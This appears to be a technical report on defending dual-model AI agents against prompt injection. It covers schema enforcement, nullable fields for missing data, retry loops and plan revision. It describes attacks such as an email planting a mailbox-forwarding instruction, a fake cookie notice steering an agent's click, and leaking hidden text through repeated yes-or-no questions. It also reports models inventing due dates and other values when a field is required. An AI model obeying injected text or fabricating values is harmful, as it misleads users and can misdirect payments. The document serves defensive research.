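When the prompt contained the schema, enforcing it cut failed answers from 7.3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But wrong values rose by 46 per cent, and the number of fully correct answers fell slightly, so enforcement made almost no difference to how many records an agent could safely act on.

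Part of the rise in wrong values comes from how errors are counted. A failed answer contains no values to mark as wrong, and a missing value can't be wrong either. When enforcement produces complete answers instead, some of the added values will be wrong.

For some models, though, enforcement turned correct answers into incorrect ones. Without enforcement, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed outright on only one email, so it had almost nothing to gain. With enforcement, its fully correct answers dropped from 433 to 364. For GPT-4o, which Tenckhoff and colleagues included for reference, answers containing an error rose from 473 to 555. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but masks that look only one step ahead could be part of it.

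Small models with poor formatting had the most to gain from schema enforcement. Most of the failures without it came from the Phi family, and the smallest Phi3 model had none once the software enforced a schema that was also in the prompt.

A quarantined model's schema should go into the prompt as well as the decoding engine. In the last row of the table, enforcing a schema that the model hadn't seen gave 40 per cent more wrong values than enforcing one that was also in the prompt. Lee and colleagues left enforcement with an unseen schema out of their own tests because it produced incoherent output.

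Tenckhoff and colleagues ranked the conditions by giving 10 points for a correct answer and subtracting 1 for a wrong value, 2 for a missing one and 15 for a failed answer. The unenforced prompt came first for 11 models, and full enforcement with the schema in the prompt came first for 8. An agent that pays invoices would need a larger penalty for a wrong value than for a failed answer, because a wrong account number sends the money to somebody else, while a failed answer leaves the bill unpaid.

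### Whether a required format makes models less accurate

The dispute over accuracy began when Tam and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason worse when they must answer in a format such as JSON, XML or YAML. Will Kurt replied for the company dottxt in *Say What You Mean* (2024). According to Geng and colleagues, he blamed the decline on weak prompts, too little context and badly designed schemas. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites Tam and colleagues' result as one reason for scoring values as well as schema compliance.

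Geng and colleagues then ran three reasoning tasks from the dispute on Llama 3.1 8B, using Kurt's set-up with small changes. The schema put a reasoning field before the answer field. On grade-school maths problems, the model scored 80.1 per cent without constraints and between 81.6 and 83.8 per cent with them. On the other two tasks, joining the last letters of names and tracking shuffled objects, the engines either left the score unchanged or raised it by up to 3.3 points.

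This result doesn't show whether asking for JSON does harm, because the unconstrained model was also told to answer in JSON and any harm from the request would affect both sides equally. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the request from that of enforcement by comparing free text, a requested format and an enforced format. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and some of the models on a writing task.

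For the six open-weight models Lee and colleagues tested, most of the loss came from the format request, which lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Masking lowered it by another 1.6. For JSON alone, their results average a loss of 5.1 points with the request and 7.2 with masking as well. The scoring may slightly understate masking's practical benefit, because they recovered answers where they could from malformed output that an agent's interpreter would have rejected.

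Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, showed no average loss when prompted to use a format. With enforced JSON, Haiku scored 1.6 points higher than in free text. In Verma's study, the same model put all its first attempts in code fences, so a model can use a format without losing accuracy and still produce output that a strict parser rejects. GPT-5.4-nano also handled enforced JSON well, but its maths test score fell 59.4 points with enforced XML. The effect appears to depend on the combination of model, format and engine.

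For open-weight models, Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by separating the task from the formatting. The model either reasoned before its visible answer or answered in free text and converted that answer in a second call. A dual-model agent could do the same without weakening its defence, as long as both calls go to the quarantined model and the free text never reaches the planner. The free-text method requires an extra call, however, and that call could miscopy a value.

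These tests measure reasoning, whereas much of an extraction call is finding and copying a value. Accuracy probably drops less for copying an account number than for solving a maths problem. The German amount is somewhere in between, because the model has to recognise the notation and convert it.

### Types as a limit on untrusted text

FIDES has another use for schemas. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry:

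$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[\text{"a"}, \text{"b"}, \text{"c"}] \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

A Boolean carries at most one bit, and a choice among three options about 1.6 bits. A string has no fixed limit, so it can hold an attacker's instructions in full. FIDES tracks each value's type alongside its security label, as a pair $(\ell, \mu)$, where $\ell$ records confidentiality and integrity and $\mu$ records the type. When the system combines values labelled $(\ell, \mu)$ and $(\ell', \mu')$, the result is labelled $(\ell \sqcup \ell', \mu \sqcup \mu')$, where $\sqcup$ gives the lowest label or type that ranks at or above both.

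Combining an untrusted Boolean with an untrusted string produces an untrusted string. A policy can let the agent create a calendar event after the planner has read an untrusted Boolean, but block it from doing so after the planner has read an untrusted string.

The label records the type but not the number of answers. Twenty Booleans combined are still labeled as a Boolean, although together they carry up to twenty bits. The risk is reduced because the planner writes the questions and an attacker can influence only the yes-or-no answers. Still, a policy that trusts Booleans might also need to limit how many the planner may read.

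In a dual-model agent, the schema has a security function, so enforcement mistakes matter more. If the quarantined model could return a sentence where the schema requires a Boolean, the planner would read the attacker's text while the policy treated it as one bit. Constrained decoding prevents this, as does checking the output afterwards and rejecting anything except true or false. When an answer is badly formatted, the check leaves the planner with nothing, whereas constrained decoding gives it a yes or a no, but neither method ensures that the answer is correct.

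Costa and colleagues also suggest constraining the planner so that it can name only variables that exist. This would rule out the invented name `#quarantined_llm-result-1.amount#`, but the planner could still pick the wrong existing variable.

Costa and colleagues judged constrained decoding unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks and evaluated FIDES without it, so nothing forced the quarantined model to return the type the planner had stated. Their judgement is plausible for this benchmark, since 26 of the 97 tasks don't need a quarantined model. Many of the others need only a summary, and because each query covers one piece of information, the model seldom has to return an object with several fields.

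But Costa and colleagues report neither a comparison run with constrained decoding nor a count of answers that had the wrong type to support this judgement. Even if constrained decoding would not have helped with "most" of the 97 tasks, it could have helped with as many as 48. Those might include some of the 20 tasks in which the next step depends on what the text contains, where a reliable yes or no is most useful.

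The tests also provide little evidence about the ranking of types. The policies that Costa and colleagues list for AgentDojo check whether the data is trusted, who may read it and whether a message contains an untrusted link. None of them checks a type, so the results can't show how many more tasks an agent could safely complete by trusting Booleans more than strings.

The finding also does not apply to Girrens and Wang's SPA, where one call returns several required fields and one malformed field can make the user's whole task fail.

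## When the text does not contain the answer

The supplier's second email says "payable on receipt", but the invoice schema requires a due date. The extraction call can end in three ways. The quarantined model can copy the phrase into the date field, which violates the schema and stops the run with an error. It can return a date that isn't in the email. Or it can report that the due date is missing, if the schema allows it.

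The original schema has no such place. If constrained decoding enforces the date format, the model can't copy the phrase either, so the only complete answer it can give is an invented date.

### What models do with a required field

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured this effect on thirteen models by changing only the answer format. The models saw social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies, and were asked to describe how people were reacting, so any concrete description was invented. They answered in prose, in JSON that accepted null or "insufficient evidence" in every field, or in JSON that required every field and offered no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

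| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to decline | JSON with required fields |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku and Opus score low in the last column mainly because they broke the format. Haiku replied in prose in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. Usman put the schema in the prompt for these models but did not enforce it, so the results don't show how Haiku would respond if the software prevented it from replying in prose.

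Telling GPT-5.5 not to infer sentiment made no difference when the fields were required, though that test had only ten trials per model. Even if a planner writes "do not guess" in its question, it still has to give the quarantined model a way to decline.

The type of field also matters. In another test, the models read support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose the customer's mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials. It never invented the required customer quote, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". A date field is more like the fixed list because it has no room for such a remark.

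These rates may not carry over to invoices, because describing a crowd's mood invites more inference than copying a date does. The subject clearly affected the rates, since Sonnet invented a reaction in 90 per cent of the social media trials but invented nothing about the untranscribed calls.

### A schema with room for a missing date

Girrens and Wang's pattern of a nullable object paired with a Boolean "found" field gives this schema for the invoice:

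```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "payee": {"type": "string"},
    "account_number": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": "number"},
    "due_found": {
      "type": "boolean",
      "description": "True only if the email states a calendar date for payment."
    },
    "due": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
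          },
          "required": ["date"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {"type": "null"}
      ],
      "description": "The due date, or null if the email does not state one."
    }
  },
  "required": ["payee", "account_number", "amount", "due_found", "due"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A correct answer for the second email is then:

```json
{
  "payee": "Nordlicht Druck GmbH",
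  "account_number": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount": 1234.5,
  "due_found": false,
  "due": null
}
```

The planner also has to change the question, for example by adding "If the email states no calendar date for payment, return null and do not work one out." This is necessary because SPA's fixed instructions tell the quarantined model to resolve implicit connections that the input reasonably supports. Without the added sentence, a model given the email's arrival date might justifiably return it as the due date.

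The Boolean and the null both record whether the model found a date, so they can contradict each other. If the model returns `true` with a null date, a plan that tests only the Boolean will try to read a date that isn't there. If it returns `false` with a date, a plan that tests only whether `due` exists will use a date the model marked as not found. Testing both takes two nested conditions, because SPA's plan language has no "and".

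None of this helps if the model doesn't use the option to decline. Usman also tested five open-weight models with constrained decoding and a schema that allowed them to decline. In 40 trials with each model, none declined to give the sentiment, the themes or a sample reaction. Two models declined to say how controversial the post was, 12 times in all, after describing the reaction in the other fields. A developer therefore needs to test the particular quarantined model on texts that lack the answer.

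*BatteryLake* (2026), a system that collects data on battery ageing, requires not only nulls for missing values but also a word-for-word passage from the source to support every value given. Software can search the document for the passage, so a model that invented a due date would also have to supply a real quotation. The search would still accept 15 October if the model quoted "payable on receipt", which is in the email but doesn't support that date. In SPA the interpreter would have to run the search, because a plan has no text functions.

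### When a better reader would not help

A null due date is a true insufficiency if the quarantined model had the right document and a clear question, but the document gives no date. The insufficiency is false if the date was in the input or a better call would have supplied it.

Suppose the planner fetches the supplier's latest email, but that email is a delivery notice. The quarantined model correctly finds no due date, and so would any other model. Only a plan that searches for the invoice can fix this. The plan also has to change if the invoice is "payable within 14 days" and the planner passes on the body of the email without its date. SPA's quarantined model receives only the inputs of the current step, so it can't look up when the email arrived or today's date.

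Even when the text really doesn't contain the answer, a step in the plan may be able to retrieve it from elsewhere. For example, the supplier's general terms might set a payment period, but the quarantined model can't fetch them, so the plan would need to include that step.

A vague question can leave the answer unclear even when the text contains it. If the planner's query is for "the date" and the invoice lists an issue date, a delivery date and a due date, a strong model may still return the one the user needs, but a weaker one may return null or the wrong date. Specifying "the date by which payment is due" solves the problem for both.

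Using a model that reads better is the right fix when the text contains the answer but the first model missed it. For example, an invoice might say "zahlbar bis 15.10.2026", German for "payable by 15 October 2026", and a model with poor German might return null.

A null looks the same whether the fact is missing or the planner forgot to pass an input. To find the cause, a developer could give a person the exact question and input that produced the null. If the person can answer, the quarantined model is at fault. If not, the developer can check whether the user's other files contain the answer, which would suggest that the plan is at fault.

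### How often models invent values or leave them out

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on the same documents. Four models each read 200 prescriptions from Indian clinics three times and returned the contents as JSON. Human annotators had marked every field as clear, hard to read but recoverable, or absent from the page.

| Model | Absent fields filled in | Clear fields left empty | Hard fields left empty |
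|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 11.3% | 22.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 14.2% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 11.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.6% | 10.5% | 19.9% |

The two models that left the fewest hard fields empty also filled in the most fields that had no answer in the text, so choosing a model that declines less often may mean accepting more invented values. Plain-text email should be easier than handwriting, so these rates probably overstate the errors on invoices. They still show that current models often make both errors, even when they are free to leave a field empty.

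The counts also don't show how much each error matters. GPT-5.6 filled in the fewest absent fields but produced the most invented medication entries, 600 in 600 runs, compared with 446 for Muse Spark. Most of the invented medication entries were wrong active ingredients. Prescriptions usually give only a brand name, and the schema includes an instruction to infer the ingredient from it.

Other benchmarks combine the errors in one score. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) distinguish omissions, where the model leaves out a value that the document contains, from hallucinations, where it supplies one that the document lacks, but their pass rate counts both as failures. They tested six models on 35 PDFs, including CVs, loan agreements and company filings. Only 4.6 per cent of field checks passed, mostly because no model produced valid output for a 369-field financial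 schema that accounted for 84 per cent of the checks. In valid outputs, 72.9 per cent of fields passed, though these tended to come from the easier documents.

Ferguson and colleagues then switched on the providers' schema enforcement, and the share of valid answers fell from 51 to 37 per cent. All three providers rejected the schema for CVs. GPT-5's pass rate on loan agreements also dropped, from 86.9 to 70.0 per cent. They suggest, as one explanation, that a model working from a prompt can skip a difficult field or write null, while an enforced schema makes it fill every required field. They did not test this separately, for instance by making the fields nullable.

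An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), uses 370 business documents and gives credit for correctly returning null. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the typical failure on dense forms. On such documents, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 76.4 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.5 per cent, both with enforced schemas. The top score, 95.5 per cent, was for a product from Zhang and colleagues' own company. The scores also reflect misread values and missed checkboxes, so they don't show how often the models invented values.

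*The Structured Output Benchmark* covers only questions whose answers are in the text, so it shows how often models get a value wrong when they have no reason to decline to answer. The best of its 21 models got 83.0 per cent of values right on ordinary text, 67.2 per cent on text from scanned documents and 23.7 per cent on meeting transcripts. In one transcript the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". On ordinary text, nearly all of GPT-5.4's answers met the schema, but fewer than half had every value right. Some of the errors would do no harm, because the scoring is strict. For example, "United States" counts as wrong where the expected answer is "American".

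Enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values on the transcripts only slightly, by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for the three models tested.

If a test leaves out absent fields, a model that fills in every field can score well. *The MODA General Attribute Suite* (2026) includes a model that describes clothes in photographs and decides which attributes apply before reporting them. Without that step, the model reported every attribute and its overall score fell from 0.63 to 0.27, but its score on the attributes that annotators had labelled rose from 0.68 to 0.70. The labels don't record absence explicitly, so some of the attributes counted as invented may be ones that the annotators skipped.

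### When stopping costs less than answering

An agent should use an extracted value only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of stopping. If $p$ is the probability that the value is wrong, $C_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong value and $C_s$ the cost of stopping, the condition is

$$p \, C_w < C_s \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{C_s}{C_w}$$

Suppose an agent's policy checks allow it to pay invoices, a wrong account number costs €1,000 on average after some of the money is recovered, and asking the user costs €5 in time. The agent should pay without asking only if the number has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong.

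Suppose also that one invoice in ten gives no account number. If the field is required and the model always fills it, at least 10 per cent of the numbers are invented, at an expected cost of €100 per payment. A nullable field helps a great deal. If the model behaved as GPT-5.6 did on the prescriptions, it would fill 7.4 per cent of absent fields and answer 88.7 per cent of clear ones. Even if it copied every number correctly when there was one, the share of returned numbers that were invented would be

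$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.074}{0.1 \times 0.074 + 0.9 \times 0.887} \approx 0.9\%$$

The expected cost is now about €9, still more than the €5 cost of asking. With these figures, the agent should ask the user before each payment unless it can check the number another way.

The same rule gives a different result for a summary. Suppose a wrong due date costs the user €4 in confusion, and having no summary costs €2 in reading time. The agent should include the date if the chance of an error is below 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected cost is only €0.40. But if the date field is nullable, the model can leave out the date and keep the rest of the summary. Declining then costs only a glance at the email, perhaps €0.20, so the threshold falls to 5 per cent. With the same 10 per cent chance of an error, the agent should now leave the date out.

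BatteryLake uses a simpler rule. It fills in as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among the filled fields below a fixed limit. That works well for a database in which most errors do about the same harm. An invoice needs a separate limit for each field, because paying a few days early does much less harm than paying the wrong person.

A target that counts only the answers found does not penalize invented ones. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested an older model that picks out passages from contracts, with thresholds set to find 90 per cent of the relevant ones. On new contracts, the model found 82.2 per cent, but it also returned text for 45.4 per cent of the questions that had no answer. A lawyer who reads every passage might accept that error rate, but it would be too high for an agent that acts on each passage.

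In a dual-model agent, neither model has all the information needed to apply the rule. The planner has the value's purpose, such as a payment or a summary, but only the quarantined model has access to the email and can check how clearly it states the value. The quarantined model doesn't have the purpose unless the planner includes it in the question. The question could require null for an account number unless the email explicitly labels it as the one to pay into, and allow a likely reading for a summary.

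## Stopping, branching and retrying after a failed extraction

Suppose the quarantined model returns "payable on receipt" where the schema requires a date. The agent can stop, take a branch that the planner wrote in advance, ask the quarantined model again, or let the planner change the plan. Stopping leaves the task unfinished. The other options can let the agent finish it, but some of them give the email's author more influence over what the agent does next.

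### Stopping

SPA's interpreter always ends the run at the first answer that breaks its schema, the first reference to a missing field or the first tool failure. The user receives a failure notice, but the planner receives no information about the failure. Girrens and Wang argue that replanning would open a feedback channel for adversarial content, because an attacker's text could influence the error, which could then influence the next plan. They apply the same rule to plans that fail a policy check. If the planner received the checker's reasons for refusing a plan, it could keep rewriting an unsafe plan until some version passed.

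Stopping doesn't undo the steps that have already run. If a plan first emails the supplier to confirm receipt and then extracts the payment details, a failed extraction leaves the confirmation sent and the bill unpaid. A planner can limit the damage by placing extraction calls before any step that affects the outside world, where the task allows.

A stopped run also leaves no stored results for later requests to use. SPA stores a request's results only after the whole request succeeds, so if it fails to extract an invoice's due date on Monday, Tuesday's "pay it" has no stored invoice to refer to. In Girrens and Wang's tests with several requests in a row, 16.8 per cent of the opportunities to reuse an earlier result had no stored result available, even with policy checks switched off. They don't break that figure down by cause, so it's unclear how much of it is due to extraction failures.

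### Branches written in advance

A plan can handle a foreseeable failure without the planner ever learning of it. With the nullable due date from the revised invoice schema, the planner could include this step:

```json
{
  "type": "condition",
  "predicate": {
    "op": "exists",
    "value": {"attr": {"var": "invoice", "path": ["due"]}}
  },
  "true_branch": [
    {"type": "display", "items": [
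      "Payment is due on ",
      {"attr": {"var": "invoice", "path": ["due", "date"]}}
    ]}
  ],
  "false_branch": [
    {"type": "display", "items": [
      "The invoice gives no calendar date for payment."
    ]}
  ]
}
```

The branch can handle a null because the schema allows one. It can't handle "payable on receipt" in the date field, because SPA ends the run before it reaches the branch's test. A plan can therefore branch on a failure only if the schema allows a value that represents that failure.

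SPA's policy checks restrict what a branch may do. Here the choice of branch depends on an untrusted email, so the checker treats every step in both branches as influenced by that email. A tool that requires trusted input can't run in either branch, even if the user supplied all its arguments. The agent might be able to report a missing due date, but it couldn't schedule the payment for a fallback date the user had named.

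Branches matter most when the planner knows little about what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing. The planner writes the whole plan without seeing the screen. As the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and locates buttons.

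A function called `verify_hypothesis` compares such a description with a statement that the planner wrote in advance, for example that a cookie notice is visible. It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the plan branches on the result. To find a button, the plan loops over several descriptions of it, which the planner also wrote before the run. For each description, it searches the screenshot and, if that finds nothing, a text list of the page's elements. If clicking doesn't change the screen, the plan retries with the next description.

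Foerster and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They took 60 tasks that a small model, UI-TARS, had solved without any defence. The defended agent solved 11 of them within three attempts when given a generic planning prompt and no `verify_hypothesis`, and 35 when given the function and detailed instructions for checking and recovering. The instructions also included general advice on navigating websites and applications, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback branches. Still, in plans without fallback branches, one error tended to lead to another, and these plans succeeded mainly on short tasks such as changing a font size.

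### Asking the quarantined model again

*Validate-and-retry* means checking an answer against the schema and asking again if it fails, usually with the error message attached. In a dual-model agent, how secure this is depends on which model receives the error message.

A validator's error message may include the answer it rejected. Several of Verma's checks do this, such as one that includes the identifier in the message when it breaks the required pattern. On the invoice, a similar check might produce `"payable on receipt" is not a valid date`. An attacker could replace the payment terms in the email with an instruction to forward the mailbox, and if the quarantined model copied it into the date field, the error would contain the instruction. A planner that read the error to find out what went wrong would then be reading the attacker's text.

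Deleting the quoted value isn't enough, because a validator that rejects an unexpected field may print the field's name, which the quarantined model could also have copied from the email. The planner should receive at most a status from a short fixed list.

The quarantined model can receive the full message, because it has already read the email and has no tools to misuse. The retry loop therefore belongs inside the quarantine:

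```text
function extract(question, text, schema, max_attempts):
    conversation = [fixed instructions, schema, question, text]
    repeat max_attempts times:
        answer = quarantined_model(conversation)
        candidate = answer without any code fence
        errors = validate(candidate, schema)
        if there are no errors:
            store candidate in a hidden variable
            return OK
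        add answer and errors to conversation
    return FAILED
```

The function returns only `OK` or `FAILED`, and the value stays in the hidden variable. Verma's loop works much the same way but doesn't remove code fences. Each retry includes all earlier answers and their errors, and the loop ends at once if the API returns an error.

Error text can also reach the planner later, if the agent saves the full message in its conversation history and shows it to the planner when the user makes the next request. Detailed messages should go to a log that the planner can't read.

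SPA could adopt such a loop without giving up its main protection. Girrens and Wang object to returning information to the planner, and a second call to the quarantined model returns none. The new answer would be trusted as little as the old one. SPA might gain less from retries than Verma's system did, though, because the programming interface already makes the quarantined model's answers follow the schema.

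### What another attempt can repair

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, a call that fails 2 per cent of the time would fail twice in a row only 0.04 per cent of the time. But the cause of the first failure is often still present on the second attempt, which makes another failure more likely.

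A schema may contradict itself, for example by requiring a list with at least three items and at most two. No answer can pass, however often the agent asks. Let $s$ be the share of calls that can never succeed, and let the other calls fail each attempt with probability $g$. The share that still fails after $n$ attempts is

$$s+(1-s)\,g^n$$

Retries reduce failures only on calls that can succeed. If 1 per cent of calls are impossible and the others fail 1 per cent of the time, a single attempt fails on about 2 per cent of calls. A second attempt lowers this to about 1 per cent, and further attempts barely change it.

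Some schemas reject every correct answer but still accept some wrong ones. For example, if the planner limits account numbers to 20 characters and the supplier's German account number has 22, an exact copy always fails. An error message about the length may then lead the model to drop two digits, and the shortened number passes.

Missing data causes a similar problem. Suppose the schema requires a due date but the document gives only "payable on receipt", and the quarantined model copies that phrase in 80 per cent of attempts and invents a date in the other 20. With one attempt, the agent gets an invented date one time in five and otherwise stops. With four attempts, the chance of an invented date rises to $1-0.8^4$, or 59 per cent, because the loop rejects every faithful copy and accepts the first invented date. A nullable field avoids this, since a null passes validation and ends the loop.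 The program shouldn't respond to that null by asking the same question again.

#### Verma's retry counts

Each of Verma's runs had three steps, so a complete run needed at least three attempts. On HotpotQA, the average number of attempts per run ranged from 3.04 with Claude Opus 4.8 to 7.96 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Across both sets of questions, 704 first attempts failed, and a later attempt repaired 679 of them.

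For the eight models other than Haiku, retries repaired all but one of 229 failures, and 806 of 807 runs finished. These models averaged about 3.3 attempts per run, roughly 10 per cent more than the minimum. If each run had stopped at its first failure, as SPA does, about a quarter would not have finished. This estimate is based on each model's first-attempt pass rate at each step and assumes that the steps fail independently. However, Verma counted an answer as repaired once it met the schema, whether or not its content was correct.

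The simple formula can describe a real model poorly, as Haiku's results show. Haiku's first attempts all failed because of code fences, so the formula, with $p$ set to zero, predicts that no retry will ever work. But retries repaired 451 of the 475 failures, because the error message changed the conversation and therefore the odds of success. Haiku dropped the fence in 310 of its second attempts and in every attempt after that.

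In the remaining 24 steps, Haiku still failed after four attempts because one field was too long. The field had been too long from the start, but the first error message covered only unreadable JSON. In 23 of these steps, Haiku received the length error just once, before its final attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before validation, as in the loop above, so that the first message identifies the real problem. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, but Verma did not test whether it would have led to more repairs.

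Telling a model what is wrong with its output doesn't always lead it to fix the error. In the only incomplete run among the other models, GPT-4o mini failed the same pattern check on its last three attempts, even though each error message stated the required pattern.

The study also can't show how much the error messages helped, because every retry included one. A bare second request might have worked nearly as well for some models. That seems unlikely for Haiku, which Verma ran at temperature zero. At that setting a model nearly always picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt would probably have produced the same fenced answer. Verma cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without an outside signal. A validation error is an outside signal, but only about form. It can show that a date is missing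 a digit, but not that the date belongs to a different invoice.

### Letting the planner revise

A planner that works in a loop can respond to failures that nobody foresaw. In the system prompt for FIDES, Costa and colleagues instruct the planner to try a modified query if a tool returns no results. If a mailbox search for "Nordlicht invoice" finds nothing, the planner can search for the supplier's name alone. A plan written in advance allows this only if it already includes the second search.

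Failed extractions are harder for the FIDES planner to detect than empty searches. The quarantined model's answer goes into a hidden variable whether it is a date or a sentence explaining that there is no date. The failure may become apparent only when a calendar or payment tool rejects the value. Even then, in Costa and colleagues' formal model, a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so an error message about an untrusted value is also untrusted and goes into another hidden variable. When a policy check blocks a call, however, FIDES notifies the planner so that it can try something else.

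The planner can use a yes-or-no query, as it does for meeting requests, to check whether the variable contains a date. If it doesn't, the planner can rephrase the question or fetch another email, though this requires extra calls.

#### The objection to a fixed status

Like a Boolean, a fixed status is too small to contain an instruction, but it can still steer the agent, and its influence grows with every repetition. An attacker can often cause a failure by leaving something out of an email, though the attacker doesn't write the planner's response. If the planner responds to a missing due date by searching the web for the supplier's payment terms, an attacker posing as the supplier could omit the date to send the agent to a page the attacker controls. Costa and colleagues' formal guarantee covers data that flows directly into a call, but not what an observer can learn from which calls the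 agent makes.

Plans fixed in advance have the same weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their computer-use plans routinely look for a button that accepts cookies. When they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the quarantined model returned its position, and the agent clicked through to a page that stood in for an attacker's site. The plan already contained the click, so separating the planner from the screen didn't prevent it. Loops that try several descriptions of a button may make such attacks easier, because the fake has to match only one of them. An attacker who only wants the task to fail needs even less, since one false answer can lead the agent into a dead end.

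A fixed plan limits an attacker to choosing among the branches it contains, but a planner in a loop can keep asking questions. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES for computer use, they let the planner read Boolean answers and noted that unlimited questions about one variable could eventually reveal everything in it. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a letter of the alphabet, so a planner that asked enough of them could spell out a hidden instruction. The researchers therefore limited each run to 70 function calls and 15 actions on the screen, and allowed the planner to reuse any one variable at most five times.

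These limits reduce the attacker's influence but don't remove it, and they also stop some legitimate tasks that need many steps. A cap on retries within the quarantine has a different purpose. If the planner receives only the final status, it gets the same amount of information after four attempts as after one, so the cap mainly saves money and makes it less likely that a wrong value eventually passes.

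In Foerster and colleagues' tests, revising the plan at every step brought no clear benefit. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved without defenses, the FIDES version, which revises its plan, solved 20 in one attempt and 40 within five. The CaMeL version, which uses fixed plans, solved 25 and 39. Because the FIDES version sends the growing history back to the planner at every step, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version. A planner that received more than Booleans might benefit more from revising its plan, but it would also be more exposed to the attacker.

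### How failures add up over a task

A task with several extraction calls has several chances to fail. If each of $m$ calls fails independently with probability $f$, and any failure ends the task, the share of tasks that stop is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

The table compares two illustrative failure rates per call, 2 per cent without retries and 1 per cent if retries repair half of the failures.

| Extraction calls in the task | Tasks stopped at 2% per call | Tasks stopped at 1% per call |
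|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 12 | 22% | 11% |
| 24 | 38% | 21% |

A failure rate that hardly affects short tasks can thus cause many long ones to fail. Halving the rate prevents 2 in 100 tasks from failing when each task has two calls, and 17 in 100 when each has 24.

The numbers 2 and 24 roughly match the branch counts that Foerster and colleagues found in 242 CaMeL plans for AgentDojo and 886 plans for OSWorld.

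| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, generic prompt | OSWorld, full instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| All branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The AgentDojo figure of 1.9 may be too high. In a separate breakdown of the same plans, Foerster and colleagues attribute 79.4 per cent of the branch conditions to loop counters and other values internal to the plan. Each plan would then have, on average, fewer than one branch that depends on a model's answer. Either way, AgentDojo plans contain few such branches, while computer-use plans contain many.

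Roughly half of the steps in a computer-use plan never run, because they belong to fallbacks that the agent doesn't need. If only 12 of 24 calls ran, a 2 per cent failure rate per call would stop about 22 per cent of tasks instead of 38 per cent. Loops raise this figure, since one line of the plan may call the quarantined model several times. Many of the branches also exist to keep a failed call from ending the task, so the formula suits these plans less well than it suits SPA, which stops at the first schema violation.

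Assuming that failures are independent probably also makes the estimate too high. A quarantined model that can't read German amounts may fail on every call in one task and on none in the next. At the same average failure rate, this clustering means that fewer tasks have failures. It also makes retries less useful, since the same model is likely to misread the same amount again.

### Repeating the whole plan

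An agent can start again with a new plan instead of repeating one call. The planner writes each plan from the user's request alone, so it gets another chance without seeing any error. The plans can run in parallel if the environment allows it.

Foerster and colleagues measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Each of the first three rows below covers only tasks that the named agent had already solved without the defence, so the undefended score would be 100 per cent. The last column gives the result that the independence formula predicts from the first-attempt rate.

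| Agent and tasks | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 5 attempts if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS, 60 tasks | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 93% |
| OpenCUA, 76 tasks | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 109 tasks | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% | 81% |
| UI-TARS, 339 tasks | 15.0% | 22.7% | not run | |

Retrying with a new plan helped a great deal, but much less than independent attempts would have, because some tasks are harder than others and a new plan may repeat the old one's mistake. With up to 20 attempts, the Claude-based agent reached about 73 per cent, so even the later attempts succeeded on some tasks that earlier ones had failed.

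Retrying helped some planners much more than others. On a smaller set of 17 tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 17.6 per cent with one attempt to 70.6 per cent with five, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 29.4 to 35.3 per cent. Foerster and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote very similar plans each time, so a retry rarely succeeded after an earlier failure. An agent might do better by asking a different model for the second plan.

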